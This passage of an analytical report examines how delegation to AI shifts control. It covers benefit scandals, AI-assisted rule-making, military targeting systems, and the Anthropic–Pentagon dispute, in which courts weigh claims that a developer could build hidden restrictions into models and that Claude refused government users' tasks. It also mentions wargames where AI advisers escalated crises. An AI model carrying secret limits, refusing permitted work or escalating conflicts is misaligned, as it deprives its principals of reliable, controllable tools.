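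### The Dutch childcare benefits scandal

The Dutch tax authority pays parents an advance towards the cost of childcare and can demand it back. From 2013, it used a risk model to help decide which applications to investigate. Officials examined those with high scores and decided what happened next. The model learned from past cases which features were associated with mistakes or fraud. One feature was whether the applicant had Dutch nationality, and the country's data protection authority later found that using it was unlawful and discriminatory.

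The tax authority and the highest administrative court at the time interpreted the law so strictly that parents could have to repay their entire benefit over a small error. Suppose childcare cost €10,000 a year, of which the benefit covered €9,000, and the parents paid €900 of their €1,000 share. With the benefit, they had paid 99% of the bill, so a proportional rule would have reclaimed about €90. The tax authority could reclaim all €9,000. It also refused payment plans to many parents it labelled as acting deliberately or with gross negligence, and some lost their homes.

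The errors therefore spread through several steps, each of which seemed to confirm the one before. The model sent more low-income parents and foreign nationals for review, officials treated paperwork mistakes as signs of fraud, and judges upheld the demands. A human reviewer was involved throughout but offered little protection, having followed the same rules and shared the same suspicion.

| | Robodebt | Dutch childcare benefits |
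|---|---|---|
| Task given to software | Calculating debts | Choosing claims to examine |
| Early official warning | Government lawyers in 2014 | National ombudsman in 2017 |
| What forced a change | A court case in 2019 | Parents, journalists and MPs, then a court ruling in 2019 |
| Political consequence | A royal commission after a change of government | The cabinet resigned in January 2021 |
| People affected | About 433,000 | Tens of thousands of families |

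In October 2019 the court abandoned its all-or-nothing interpretation, and the tax authority stopped using the risk model in 2020. In December 2020 a parliamentary inquiry concluded that officials, ministers, parliament and the courts had all failed the parents. The prime minister, Mark Rutte, resigned with his cabinet but returned to office after the next election. Prosecutors declined to charge the tax authority, but the data protection authority fined it €2.75 million. Compensating the parents took much longer than switching off the model, and was still under way more than five years after the resignations.

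People outside the responsible agencies forced the change in both countries. They could do so because they had lawyers, newspapers, members of parliament and independent judges, and because each agency could still do its work without the software. If either agency had depended on software that none of its staff could replace, a court order to stop using it might also have stopped the benefits. Reversal can take years even without such dependence, and we can't tell from these scandals how much longer it would take with it.

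### Language models in rule-making

Governments now use language models for work that requires judgement, including some of the work of making rules. British officials use a tool called Consult to sort the public's responses to policy proposals. In 2025 they tried it on more than 2,000 responses to a Scottish consultation about cosmetic procedures such as lip fillers, and it identified themes that closely matched those officials found. The British government hopes such tools can save 75,000 days of work a year.

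This delegation is easy to reverse as long as officials can still read the responses themselves. They also need to keep reading a sample, as in the benefits office example, because a minister might never see an unusual objection that the tool puts in the wrong group.

The Department of Government Efficiency, a cost-cutting team that President Trump set up in 2025, built an AI tool to identify federal regulations that the law doesn't require. According to documents that the Washington Post obtained that July, the team hoped to eliminate about 100,000 of 200,000 regulations by January 2026. The housing department had already used the tool to make decisions on 1,083 sections of regulation in under two weeks. In that time, one full-time reviewer would have had four to five minutes per section, and ten reviewers dividing the work would have had about 45 minutes. A housing official told the newspaper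 that the tool had misread the law several times.

The Department of Transportation planned to have Google's Gemini write first drafts of new regulations, according to internal records reported in January 2026. Staff heard that the model could produce a draft in about 20 minutes and do 80% to 90% of the writing. The department's top lawyer said the rules only needed to be good enough. The United Arab Emirates has announced a broader plan, in which a new office uses AI to help draft and amend laws and track their effects.

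American law provides checks that Robodebt's victims lacked. Agencies generally have to publish a proposed rule, consider the public's comments and explain their decision, and a court can strike down a rule if the explanation is inadequate. People could therefore discover an AI error before it harms anyone. But the checks depend on somebody at the agency understanding the rule well enough to defend it. They would also be weaker if companies used AI to write thousands of comments and officials used AI to summarise them.

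A minister or agency head still has to sign a rule after it is drafted. Whether that signature amounts to a decision depends on how much work goes into reviewing the draft and who is left to do it. The Department of Transportation lost more than 100 lawyers in the first year of Trump's second term. If it doesn't replace them, it will have fewer people who could draft a rule without the model or notice a mistake in one the model drafted.

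## Observed delegation in the armed forces

Because an air strike cannot be undone, most armed forces promise that a person will approve the use of force, even as they let AI do more of the preparation. The value of that approval depends on how much time the person has and what they can check.

### The steps of a targeting decision

Soldiers call the sequence from spotting a target to hitting it the kill chain. American joint forces divide it into find, fix, track, target, engage and assess, as the Modern War Institute's *Targeting at Machine Speed* explains. The table below uses plainer names.

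| Step | Question | Where AI enters |
|---|---|---|
| Detect | Is something there? | Software scans satellite images and sensor data |
| Identify | What or who is it? | Software recognises vehicles or links a person to an armed group |
| Select | Is it worth striking, and with what? | Software ranks targets and suggests weapons |
| Approve | Is the strike lawful and authorised? | Officially a human decision, based on material that AI helped to prepare |
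| Strike | How does the weapon reach the target? | Software navigates or follows the target |
| Assess | Did the strike work? | Software compares images from before and after |

AI has moved furthest into the early steps of the kill chain. In March 2026, a US defence official said that the military might ask generative AI to rank a list of targets for people to vet, according to the Genetic Literacy Project's *Pentagon nears use of untested AI in life-and-death war targeting decisions* (2026). Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth told senators that "AI is not making lethal decisions". However, ABC17 News points out that the law makes commanders responsible for those decisions but doesn't explicitly limit where in the kill chain they can use AI.

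### Maven

The US military's main targeting software is the Maven Smart System, made by Palantir. It combines intelligence from many sources, suggests targets and helps staff match them with weapons. *Beyond Targeting* (Mikolic-Torreira and Probasco, 2026) reports that 20 people in the Army's XVIII Airborne Corps used it in 2022 to do targeting work that had taken 2,000 people during the 2003 invasion of Iraq. The comparison covers only targeting staff, not pilots, gun crews or mechanics.

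Maven had about 20,000 active users in 2025. That rose to about 50,000 in January 2026 and more than 100,000 by September, according to a Pentagon official cited in *More than 100K personnel use Maven Smart System* (Harper, 2026). Much of the growth came during the war with Iran. According to CSIS's *What Is Maven Smart System, and What Does It Do?*, Maven helped the United States strike more than 1,000 targets in the first 24 hours, ten times as many as was possible before. The Pentagon's chief AI officer, Cameron Stanley, put the total at 13,000 targets in 38 days (quoted in Harper, 2026).

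That is one target every 86 seconds on the first day and about one every four minutes over the whole period. Many teams worked at once, so these averages don't show how long anyone spent on a decision. They also include any mistaken strikes, and they come largely from officials who want the military to use more AI. In early tests, Maven identified objects correctly about 60% of the time, compared with 84% for the corps's own analysts.

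The corps aimed to help a commander process 1,000 tactical decisions an hour, according to a 2024 study quoted in Army Times' *This system may allow small Army teams to probe 1,000 targets*. Twenty people dividing those decisions equally would have 72 seconds for each, while a commander who had to approve them all personally would have 3.6 seconds. Not every tactical decision is a strike, but at that speed the commander could do little more than confirm what the staff and the software had prepared.

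Human approval can also fail for reasons unrelated to speed. In February 2026, an American strike hit an Iranian elementary school and killed at least 168 children, according to Iranian state media. Global Security Review's *Why the First AI War Is Still a Human Struggle* attributes the strike to outdated intelligence rather than AI, and says people had validated it. This is a commentator's view, not an investigative finding. If it is right, human review offered little protection because the reviewers were checking outdated information.

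### Lavender

The most detailed public account of AI used to target individuals concerns Israel's war in Gaza. In April 2024, the Israeli-Palestinian magazine +972 reported on a system called Lavender, based on interviews with six anonymous Israeli intelligence officers. They said Lavender rated almost every person in Gaza on how likely they were to belong to an armed group, and early in the war marked as many as 37,000 people as suspected militants. One officer described spending about 20 seconds on each target, mainly to check that the target was a man. The officers said the army knew from a sample that the system was wrong about 10% of the time.

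If that rate applied to the whole list, about 3,700 people were on it by mistake. At 20 seconds each, one officer could have approved all 37,000 names in about 206 hours, or 26 eight-hour days. At ten minutes each, approving them would have taken more than two years of eight-hour days with no days off.

The Israeli military disputes this account. It says it doesn't use AI to identify militants or predict who is one, that Lavender is only a database for cross-referencing intelligence, and that analysts must independently check whether each target is lawful. In July 2026, Mikolic-Torreira and Probasco still listed Lavender, along with Maven, among systems that support military decisions, but that classification doesn't show how carefully officers checked Lavender's output.

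Even by the officers' account, commanders kept control of the policy, deciding to rely on Lavender and allowing strikes on junior militants that were expected to kill 15 or 20 civilians. Lavender is therefore evidence that review of individual targets can become a formality, but not that the army lost control of its campaign.

### Drones in Ukraine

In Ukraine, drones carry out about 80% of strike missions on both sides, according to CSIS's *Defining Autonomy*. A typical strike by one small attack drone still involves a pilot, someone watching the sensors, an engineer who prepares the explosive and a commander who decides whether to attack, for a total of three to six people.

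Jamming is the main reason to automate the drone itself, because most drones are useless once they lose contact with the pilot. Software that recognises targets and helps with navigation is now routine in Ukraine. A pilot can choose a target and let the software steer the final approach even if the signal fails. A person still decides what to attack, but slightly earlier.

It is less clear whether any drone in the war operates entirely without humans. CSIS writes that nobody has fielded such a drone and that Russia's V2U comes closest, but later in the same analysis says Russia is already fielding fully autonomous systems. The first statement is more specific and fits better with the size of today's drone crews.

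Ukraine's other important software, Delta, works more like Maven. It combines reports from drones, satellites, acoustic sensors and civilians into a shared picture of the battlefield. It began in 2016 as a digital map drawn by volunteers.

### American rules

The Pentagon's main policy on autonomous weapons is Directive 3000.09, which dates from 2012. It defines them as weapons that, once activated, can select and engage targets without further human intervention. Designers must allow commanders and operators to exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment" over the use of force. The directive doesn't clearly define "appropriate", and it doesn't require a person to approve each strike.

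The Pentagon's policy on autonomous weapons does not ban any particular weapon, an official told Breaking Defense (2023) when the department revised it. Senior officials have to review some autonomous weapons, but the deputy defence secretary can waive most of that review for "urgent military need". In 2019, a spokesperson told Breaking Defense that no weapon had yet been required to go through the review.

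In March 2026, Human Rights Watch's *US Military’s Dangerous Slide Toward Fully Autonomous Killing* (2026) warned that a January Pentagon memo had apparently dropped the human-judgment requirement. The directive was still in force in June, when the White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026) ordered the Pentagon to update it within 90 days and then review it every year. It isn't publicly clear whether the Pentagon met that deadline. Senator Ruben Gallego (2026) wrote to Hegseth that a rushed revision could cut testing short or limit commanders' ability to exercise judgment.

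A Senate committee's draft defence bill would set firmer rules, according to the Arms Control Association's *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules* (2026). Autonomous weapons would have to let operators supervise them, stop them and take manual control, and would have to record how they selected targets. The bill would prohibit AI from deciding to launch a nuclear weapon, but it urges the Pentagon to "maximize uses" of autonomous systems elsewhere. It would give an important role to the Pentagon's operational testing office, whose budget the Pentagon has proposed to cut by two-thirds.

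Another gap in Directive 3000.09 is that its definition of an autonomous weapon excludes systems that only recommend targets. Maven could therefore influence thousands of strikes without counting as an autonomous weapon. CSIS wants the definition to include software that selects targets and directs weapons. Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Congress Wants Controls on How AI is Used for Targeting and Planning* reports that a House proposal would instead require separate guidelines for AI that recommends or materially influences the use of force.

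### The United Nations talks

Governments have discussed autonomous weapons since 2014 under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, a UN treaty that restricts arms such as blinding lasers. In 2023 they asked a group of experts to work out elements of a possible agreement and report to a review conference in November 2026. The group works by consensus, so a single military power can block a result.

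Support is much broader in the UN General Assembly, where no country has a veto. In December 2024, 166 countries voted for more talks on autonomous weapons and only three, including Russia, voted against. The United States voted in favour but opposed a similar resolution a year later. These votes are not binding. In September 2026, Zampaglione, Fukai Sanchez and Castro still called the norms "contested and incomplete" in *The Governance Of AI-Driven Systems For The Military*.

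An anti-personnel mine is a crude autonomous weapon that explodes whether a soldier or a child sets it off. Most countries have banned these mines under a 1997 treaty, but Russia, China and the United States never joined. Finland, Poland and the Baltic states have since weakened the treaty by leaving it because they feared a Russian attack.

### Does waiting for approval lose wars?

The competitive argument for delegation is that an army that waits for human approval will lose to one that doesn't, so every army must eventually stop waiting. CSIS argues that people won't be able to keep up with the volume of data and speed of decisions in future wars, and that Russia learns from every engagement while the United States deliberates. In Task & Purpose's *AI is meant to speed up ‘kill chain,’ not control it*, retired general Ross Coffman says that China, Russia, North Korea and Iran aim to take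 humans out of the decision.

Faster preparation strengthens the argument for reducing the time spent on human approval. Suppose a strike takes ten hours to prepare and ten minutes to approve. Approval is then less than 2% of the total time. If AI cuts preparation to ten seconds, the same approval takes up 98% of the total, and a commander who wants to go faster can save almost no time anywhere else.

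Whether the saving matters depends on the task. The times in this table are hypothetical, except for the 72-hour lead time that Mikolic-Torreira and Probasco report for planning American air missions.

| Task | Time available | Time for all other steps | With a 30-second approval | With a ten-minute approval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shooting down a missile | 40 seconds | 20 seconds | Too late | Too late |
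| Hitting a launcher before it moves | 10 minutes | 8 minutes | In time | Too late |
| Bombing a bridge on a planned mission | 72 hours | 60 hours | In time | In time |

Missile defence is the clearest case for automation, and armed forces accepted it long ago. In the 1980s, the American Patriot and Aegis systems could engage incoming missiles automatically once their operators had switched on that mode. A quick human approval may be enough for a strike on a mobile launcher, however, and removing the human from a strike on a bridge would gain nothing.

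Faster decisions also don't help a force that is waiting for supplies. Mikolic-Torreira and Probasco warn that artillery units using Maven will quickly run out of ammunition unless resupply speeds up too. They found that the main obstacle to using AI for resupply and air planning was getting the data, much of which is in individual units' slides and spreadsheets.

The war in Ukraine is the best available test of whether human approval is already a decisive handicap, since both armies have had years of fighting and strong reasons to automate. If it were, they should have begun to remove crews from drone strikes. They haven't, although the technology may not be reliable enough yet. Delta's success also suggests that an army can gain a great deal from faster information while people still decide what to attack.

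Commanders have their own reasons to keep control. They need to know where their troops are safe, stop an attack when a ceasefire begins and avoid hitting an ally. Retired general David Deptula, who planned the air attacks of the 1991 Gulf War, told Task & Purpose that AI should support the kill chain rather than control it. An unpredictable weapon can also start a fight nobody wanted. The wargame experiments suggest that AI advisers can make a crisis worse.

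The competitive argument is therefore convincing for missile defence and for drones that lose their signal, but not for war in general. The greater danger is that armies keep the approval step but shorten it until it gives humans little real control. Craig Martell, then the Pentagon's AI chief, told The Washington Times (2024) that he no longer thought a human could be in the loop for every autonomous decision. An article in The Cove, an Australian Army publication, describes commanders who have 90 seconds to act on AI recommendations they can't fully audit.

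### Who gains control

Delegation to AI in the armed forces could cause humans in general to lose control of the use of force, as the theory of gradual disempowerment predicts. It could instead give a few humans control, because needing fewer soldiers would make it easier for them to seize or keep power.

There is only limited evidence of a general loss of control. Reviews have become shorter, and armies may come to depend on software they can't replace. If the XVIII Airborne Corps lost Maven, it might need another 1,980 people to work at the same pace. But leaders still chose to attack Iran and Gaza, set the rules for strikes and could order the strikes to stop. None of these cases involves an AI system that kept fighting when its commanders wanted it to stop.

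The evidence that fewer people can control more force is stronger, though it covers only part of military work. When 20 people prepare targets instead of 2,000, a commander needs far fewer people to cooperate, and fewer are in a position to notice an unlawful order, object to it or tell a journalist. Drones could also reduce the number of people needed for the fighting itself. At three to six people per drone, flying 1,000 drones at once takes 3,000 to 6,000 people. If one person could supervise 20 drones, 50 people would be enough, not counting those who load and repair the drones.

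The evidence doesn't show that a leader could do without human soldiers, which a coup with automated forces would require. The number of people using Maven has grown, and Ukraine and Russia still need huge numbers of soldiers.

The United States is bringing its scattered drone programmes together under one headquarters, the new Autonomous Warfare Command. It is supposed to begin operating by 1 October 2027, according to *Internal Pentagon memo sets near-term deadlines to firm up Autonomous Warfare Command* (Vincent, 2026). Its purpose is to build and field unmanned systems faster, but a single command for such weapons makes it more important who can give it orders and who can refuse them. NSPM-11 requires military AI to follow the law and respect the chain of command, but doesn't say what the AI should do if an order from the top is illegal. Congress could settle that when it considers the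 new command's powers, but the Pentagon's memo says the defence secretary can delegate existing authority if Congress doesn't pass the necessary legislation.

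## Conflicts between AI companies and governments

The Pentagon has to buy its AI models from companies, and in early 2026 one of them, Anthropic, refused its terms. Their dispute is the best test so far of whether an AI company can resist a powerful state. If techno-feudalism leads to rule by companies, a company should eventually be able to win such a dispute because the government can't do without the company.

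### The two uses that Anthropic refused

American defence and intelligence agencies have used Anthropic's Claude since 2024. The Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026) gives the fullest account of the conflict between Anthropic and the Pentagon. Anthropic's terms for the Pentagon had always prohibited the mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare. The Pentagon nevertheless gave the company a Top Secret clearance and, in July 2025, an agreement worth up to $200 million over two years.

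That autumn, the Pentagon asked Anthropic to allow "all lawful uses" instead. Anthropic gave up most of its other restrictions but kept these two. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, argued that Claude could not yet carry out autonomous warfare reliably, and that existing law was not written for the surveillance AI makes possible. For example, an agency could use AI to read millions of records that it holds lawfully but never had the staff to read.

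Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth met Amodei on 24 February 2026. Hegseth called the concerns understandable, but said other suppliers had never raised them and would never hold a veto over the Pentagon. He gave Anthropic three days to agree. If it refused, he would designate it a supply-chain risk, or might use the Defense Production Act to make it supply Claude without the restrictions. The threats contradict each other, since one treats Claude as a danger to national security and the other treats it as essential.

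Amodei refused. On 27 February, President Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's technology, and Hegseth announced that no company doing business with the military could have commercial dealings with Anthropic. OpenAI announced a deal with the Pentagon at about the same time. On 3 March, Hegseth formally designated Anthropic a supply-chain risk under two laws, so Anthropic had to sue in two courts.

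### Two courts, two answers

Judge Rita Lin ruled for Anthropic in California, but a D.C. Circuit appeals panel ruled against it two to one in *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War* (2026).

| | California, 27 August 2026 | Washington, 25 September 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Who can pose a supply-chain risk under the law? | "An adversary" | "Any person" |
| Why did the government act? | To punish Anthropic for criticising it | Because Anthropic refused an essential contract term |
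| Did Anthropic get a fair hearing? | No, the penalty came first | Yes, it received prompt notice and could respond |
| Result | The designation and the wider bans are unlawful | The Pentagon may exclude Claude from its supply chain |

Lin found no evidence for the government's argument that Anthropic could disable or alter Claude during a war. Once Claude is running on a Pentagon system, Anthropic can't change it, shut it down or see what users ask it. She also thought the government had not behaved as if it feared sabotage. The day after the designation, the under secretary who had called Anthropic hostile wrote to Amodei that they were "very close" to a contract. By April, according to news reports in the court record, the National Security Agency was deploying Anthropic's new model, Mythos.

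The government then shifted to a fear that Anthropic would secretly build limits into a future model before delivery and that the Pentagon's tests might miss them, according to an Anthropic brief quoted by Law & Crime. This argument persuaded the majority of the court in Washington. Judge Gregory Katsas wrote that Anthropic admits to building restrictions into Claude and that these had already stopped it from doing tasks for government users. He added that a disagreement during an overseas operation had left the Pentagon unsure whether Claude would work when needed. Lin found the incidents in her case less alarming. The health officials whose requests Claude refused were using the ordinary commercial version, and Amodei had told the Pentagon that he had no objection to the operation.

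The courts disagreed less about the technology than their results suggest. A developer can lose all control over a model it has delivered and still decide how the next one behaves. Katsas said at oral argument that AI would be totally different in three months, according to Axios' *Government doubles down on Anthropic blacklisting in court arguments* (2026). A customer who always needs the newest model depends on the developer's training choices, even if the developer never accesses the customer's computers. The Pentagon feared something like the secret loyalties that Davidson and colleagues describe, although Anthropic had stated its two restrictions openly.

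### The arguments about who should decide

The Pentagon's best argument is about accountability, since voters can remove a president but not the head of a software company. In *AFPI Responds to Federal Court's Ruling* (Thayer, 2026), Joel Thayer, who also filed a brief for the government, accepts that a company may criticise the government and decline its business, but he objects to a critical supplier keeping control over lawful military uses of its technology. The Pentagon also said that Anthropic had offered to grant exceptions if officers phoned to ask, which would be impractical in a war.

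Anthropic's lawyer replied that the Pentagon could simply choose not to buy Claude, according to Bloomberg's report on the appeals hearing, *Appeals Court Skeptical Anthropic Can Block US Supply-Risk Label* (2026). This answers the worry about a veto as long as other suppliers exist, but the argument would be much weaker if Anthropic had the only model good enough for the job.

The dissenting judge, Karen Henderson, thought Congress had aimed the law at saboteurs and spies. She warned that under the majority's reading, any contractor becomes a security risk if it is able and willing to enforce restrictions the Pentagon considers unreasonable. *D.C. Circuit’s Anthropic Decision Expands the Range of Activities* (2026) agrees with her, though its publisher, CCIA, is a technology trade group that supported Anthropic in court.

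On 13 October, Anthropic asked the full appeals court to rehear the case. The court had not decided on the request by 20 November, when Samuel Morse wrote in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic's Case Next?* that he expected it to agree, because it had reversed panel rulings that favoured the executive in three major cases since 2018. In August, Axios expected the government to appeal against the California ruling too (*Judge blocks Pentagon's Anthropic blacklist*, 2026).

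### Who would control the model

| Outcome | What the Pentagon could do | What Anthropic would keep |
|---|---|---|
| The appeals ruling stands | Exclude a supplier that insists on restrictions, and stop contractors from using it for Pentagon work | The right to refuse, at the cost of that business |
| The full court reverses it | Buy from someone else | The right to refuse without being labelled a security risk |
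| The government uses the Defense Production Act | Try to force Anthropic to supply Claude without the restrictions | Whatever the courts left it |

Anthropic does not get a say in military operations in any of these cases. Even Lin wrote that the Pentagon is free to choose another supplier. The most Anthropic can win in court is the freedom to refuse the Pentagon's terms without further punishment.

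An AI company's freedom to refuse a government's demands could limit that government's power, just as soldiers can limit it by refusing orders. But competition, which protects customers from a dominant supplier, also makes it easier for a government to replace a company that refuses on ethical grounds. One company's refusal therefore achieves little unless its competitors also refuse, which is the same coordination problem that officers face in a coup. Employees of OpenAI and Google filed a brief supporting Anthropic, but only in a personal capacity.

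The time needed to replace Claude is a rough measure of how much the government depended on it. The personnel office blocked Claude immediately, and the Treasury had removed it by the end of the following week. The Pentagon needed a long transition and gave itself 180 days, but its dependence on Claude was not great enough to make it accept Anthropic's terms.

Reuters' *US appeals court upholds Pentagon’s blacklisting of Anthropic* (2026) reports that Anthropic says the designation has cost it billions of dollars in lost business. The Justice Department told the California court that contractors could still use Claude for work unrelated to the Pentagon. But after the appeals ruling, *What Anthropic Security Ruling Means For Gov't Contractors*, written by lawyers in Law360, suggested that contractors consider whether to drop Anthropic's products entirely. A government can therefore hurt a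 company well beyond what the law requires, because other businesses don't want to take the risk.

### Ant Group and Beijing's control of technology companies

China's government has moved faster against its technology companies, and no court has blocked it. Ant Group, which runs the payment app Alipay, planned a share sale for November 2020 that would have been the largest in history, raising at least $34 billion. On 24 October its founder, Jack Ma, accused regulators of stifling innovation and compared Chinese banks to pawnshops. Regulators summoned him on 2 November, and the Shanghai stock exchange suspended the sale the next day, two days before trading was due to begin.

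The authorities then made Ant restructure under the supervision of the central bank. In 2021 they fined Alibaba, the shopping company Ma had also founded, about $2.8 billion for abusing its market position. By January 2023, Ma had agreed to cut his voting share in Ant from more than 50% to about 6%. Ant had more than a billion users, and its app was part of daily life in China. Its users' dependence gave Ma almost no protection, although the techno-feudal thesis implies that such a company should be very hard to discipline.

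Other Chinese companies had similar experiences. In July 2021, regulators removed the ride-hailing company Didi from app stores days after it had listed its shares in New York, and later fined it about $1.2 billion. Also in July 2021, the government banned for-profit tutoring in core school subjects, which destroyed most of the tutoring industry.

But Beijing also needs these companies. Investors lost confidence during the campaign, which contributed to slower growth. In February 2025, Xi Jinping invited Ma and other entrepreneurs, including the founder of DeepSeek, to a televised meeting and encouraged them to invest.

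China's government now steers AI companies more than it punishes them. Under rules from 2023, public chatbots must uphold "core socialist values", and many need a security assessment before release. State investors hold 1% stakes in subsidiaries of ByteDance and Alibaba, with special rights such as a board seat. The "AI Plus" plan of August 2025 sets targets for how widely the economy should use AI. The authorities have also pressed companies to use Chinese chips, even though Nvidia's are better.

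The American and Chinese governments each got most of what they wanted from the company that defied them. But Anthropic could sue, win one of its two cases, keep criticising the government and file to sell shares to the public eight months after the president denounced it, whereas Ma largely disappeared from public life for months. A dispute with the state is dangerous for any company in China, while in the United States it is expensive but survivable, at least for a company with many private customers.

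### Election spending and lobbying

Companies have more influence before a law passes than after they have fallen out with the government. Leading the Future, a political fund that opposes strict state regulation of AI, said it had raised $125 million in 2025 for the 2026 elections. Its main backers include the investment firm Andreessen Horowitz and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman. Meta committed about $65 million to state elections. Anthropic gave $20 million to Public First Action, a group that supports candidates who favour AI safeguards.

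Leading the Future's $125 million is about 1.4% of the roughly $8.9 billion that all candidates and outside groups spent on the 2022 midterm elections. But the fund's money can matter more in a primary with few voters, or if it frightens politicians it never targets. The fund chose Alex Bores, who had sponsored New York's AI safety law, as its first target when he ran for Congress. Legislators elsewhere might take that as a warning whether or not Bores won.

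The companies also lobby officials directly. Meta reported spending about $26 million on federal lobbying in 2025, while OpenAI and Anthropic each reported about $3 million. These figures exclude state lobbying, donations and the influence the companies have because few other organisations understand the technology.

Companies can use that expertise more directly by writing a bill. On 16 October 2026, Politico published a confidential AI bill that Anthropic had been circulating in Congress. It would let outside evaluators test models without a licence, and the government could block a model only if it proved to a court that the model posed an imminent catastrophic risk. Safety advocates called it weaker than the main bill already before Congress. They had reason to worry about the burden of proof, because a government that must wait until a catastrophe is imminent may act too late. But the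 dispute with the Pentagon shows why a company would want a judge to approve any order blocking its model.

The draft would also have overridden some state laws. Anthropic said this wording was "not precise enough" and promised to rewrite it. The episode shows that an AI company can give legislators its own draft text, and that public criticism can make it back down. Congress has not passed the bill.

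### State laws that the industry opposed

The industry has often weakened state safety laws but has not prevented them. In 2024, California's governor vetoed a bill that OpenAI, Meta and many investors opposed. A year later he signed a narrower one, SB 53, which Anthropic supported and industry groups opposed. Since January 2026, it has required large developers to publish safety frameworks and report serious incidents.

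New York's legislature passed the RAISE Act in June 2025 with fines of up to $10 million for a first violation. After lobbying by technology companies, the governor negotiated the maximum down to $1 million before signing the act. It takes effect on 1 January 2027 and applies to developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue, so the fine for a first violation will always be less than 0.2% of a developer's annual revenue. In July 2026, Illinois became the first state to require annual independent audits, starting in 2028.

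Many AI companies would prefer a single, lighter federal law. In July 2025, the Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove a ten-year ban on state AI regulation from a budget bill. That December, Trump ordered the Justice Department to challenge state AI laws in court, but states continued to legislate. The president gave the industry help that Congress had refused, which is evidence of industry influence over one part of the government.

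These laws are weak evidence that governments control AI companies, because publishing a safety framework and paying a small fine hardly change how a company behaves. But the laws do show that the companies have not captured the whole state. This is partly because the companies are divided. Anthropic and OpenAI's president have funded opposing sides in the same elections, so a politician who loses one company's support can look for another's.

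### Who controls the companies

If companies came to rule, their voting structures would determine who held power. Anthropic's filing of 26 October 2026 gives public shareholders almost no power, according to Fortune. The Long-Term Benefit Trust, whose trustees may not directly own Anthropic shares, elects a majority of the board. The seven co-founders hold, through a company, a single share that carries 50.1% of the vote on almost everything else.

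The founders' control doesn't depend on how much of Anthropic they own, so each can give away the 80% of their equity they have pledged without losing voting power. Their control ends if the number of founders in the holding company stays below three for 90 days. The trust's power has no end date but can be amended.

Meta concentrates control in one person. Mark Zuckerberg owns nearly all of a special class of shares with ten votes each, while ordinary shares have one. Someone who owns a fraction s of a company's shares in this form, and no others, has this share of the votes:

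10s/(1 + 9s)

Zuckerberg owns between 13% and 14% of Meta, which gives him about 61% of the votes. He would lose his majority only if he sold enough shares to own less than about 9% of the company. He can also replace the whole board, whereas Anthropic's founders can't choose most of their company's directors.

Anthropic's structure spreads control among more people and could protect an unprofitable decision, such as refusing the Pentagon, from angry investors. It doesn't make the company answerable to the public, since neither the founders nor the trustees face an election. It also doesn't protect the company from a government. The Defense Production Act would apply to Anthropic in the same way no matter who held the votes.

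### Companies, states or an alliance

Rule by companies is the scenario that fits these cases worst. Millions of people used Ant's products and a large army used Anthropic's, but neither company could make a government accept its terms. Both faced powerful states, though, and a company may find a weaker state easier to dominate, as the East India Company did in Bengal.

In China, the state fairly clearly controls its companies. The American government also has more power than AI companies in a direct conflict, but judges and state legislatures limit how the president can use that power. Those limits will be stronger if the full appeals court sides with Anthropic. If it doesn't, other AI companies will have a good reason to accept whatever the Pentagon calls lawful.

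An alliance between AI companies and the government may be more typical than rule by either one, because conflicts between them are the exception. Most of Anthropic's competitors reached agreement with the Pentagon without a lawsuit, and companies that get favourable rules in return for cooperating have no reason to sue. Public disputes therefore make companies and governments look more opposed than they usually are. An alliance could concentrate power further than either side could alone, since the government would have the companies' technology and the companies would have the government's protection. This fits the scenario of rival blocs better than that of techno-feudalism, because a government that fears a foreign rival has a reason both to favour its AI companies and to punish any that refuse to help.

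## Expert surveys and probability estimates

Court cases can't show how likely an alliance between AI companies and a government is to end in extreme concentration of power, so researchers have asked experts for probabilities, and some writers have published their own. These numbers are opinions rather than measured frequencies, and two similar percentages can refer to very different outcomes.

### The Delphi study

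Saeri, Graham and colleagues (2026), in *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence*, asked 272 experts from 37 countries to rate 24 risks from AI. They used the Delphi method, in which experts answer anonymously, read each other's answers and reasons, and can then change their own answers. The three rounds ran between September and November 2025, and 214 experts completed all of them.

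Participants needed at least two years in a relevant job (for example, at an AI laboratory or government agency) or three substantial research contributions on AI risk or governance. They rated only the risks they knew about, so between 34 and 163 people rated each risk.

For each risk, the experts divided 100 percentage points among five levels of harm, from negligible (1) to catastrophic (5), over the five years to September 2030. The expected severity is the average level, weighted by probability. For example, an expert might assign 4% to negligible, 15% to minor, 29% to substantial, 34% to severe and 18% to catastrophic. The expected severity would be 3.47, which was also the panel's average for power centralisation.

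The experts did this once for a future without new measures against AI risks, and once for a future with "pragmatic and cost-effective" measures. These five risks had the highest expected severity without new measures:

| Risk | Expected severity | Chance of catastrophe (95% interval) | Chance with pragmatic measures |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dangerous capabilities | 3.49 | 21.5% (16.9–26.4) | 12% |
| Weapons and cyberattacks | 3.49 | 21.0% (15.1–27.5) | 12% |
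| Competitive dynamics | 3.49 | 16.6% (12.0–21.6) | 7% |
| Power centralisation | 3.47 | 18.0% (12.1–24.8) | 11% |
| False information | 3.44 | 12.8% (8.9–18.1) | 5–10% |

The order within this group means little, because the severity scores are almost equal and the intervals overlap. Power centralisation also came second when all the experts, whatever their specialism, chose the three risks that worried them most. It appeared on 23.5% of their lists, while weapons and cyberattacks came first with 26.8%.

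The experts thought pragmatic measures would cut the chance of catastrophe from competitive dynamics by more than half, but the chance of catastrophe from power centralisation by only about two-fifths. One expert explained that the organisations developing AI are often the best placed to capture its benefits, which technical fixes alone can't change.

Loss of human agency, the risk closest to gradual disempowerment, was not among the top five. With pragmatic measures, its estimated chance of catastrophe was between 5% and 10%, since all 24 risks stayed at 5% or more and only five exceeded 10%. But the estimates cover only five years, and gradual disempowerment may take decades. Saeri and colleagues also acknowledge that experts may find a security disaster easier to imagine than a gradual social change, and may have rated security risks higher as a result. The lower rank is therefore only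 weak evidence that gradual disempowerment is less dangerous in the long run.

### What the 18% covers

The study defined power centralisation as AI concentrating power and resources in certain groups, especially those that own or have access to powerful AI, so that benefits are shared unfairly and inequality grows. This is much broader than Stead and Hobbs's definition of extreme power concentration, which requires most people to be irreversibly disempowered.

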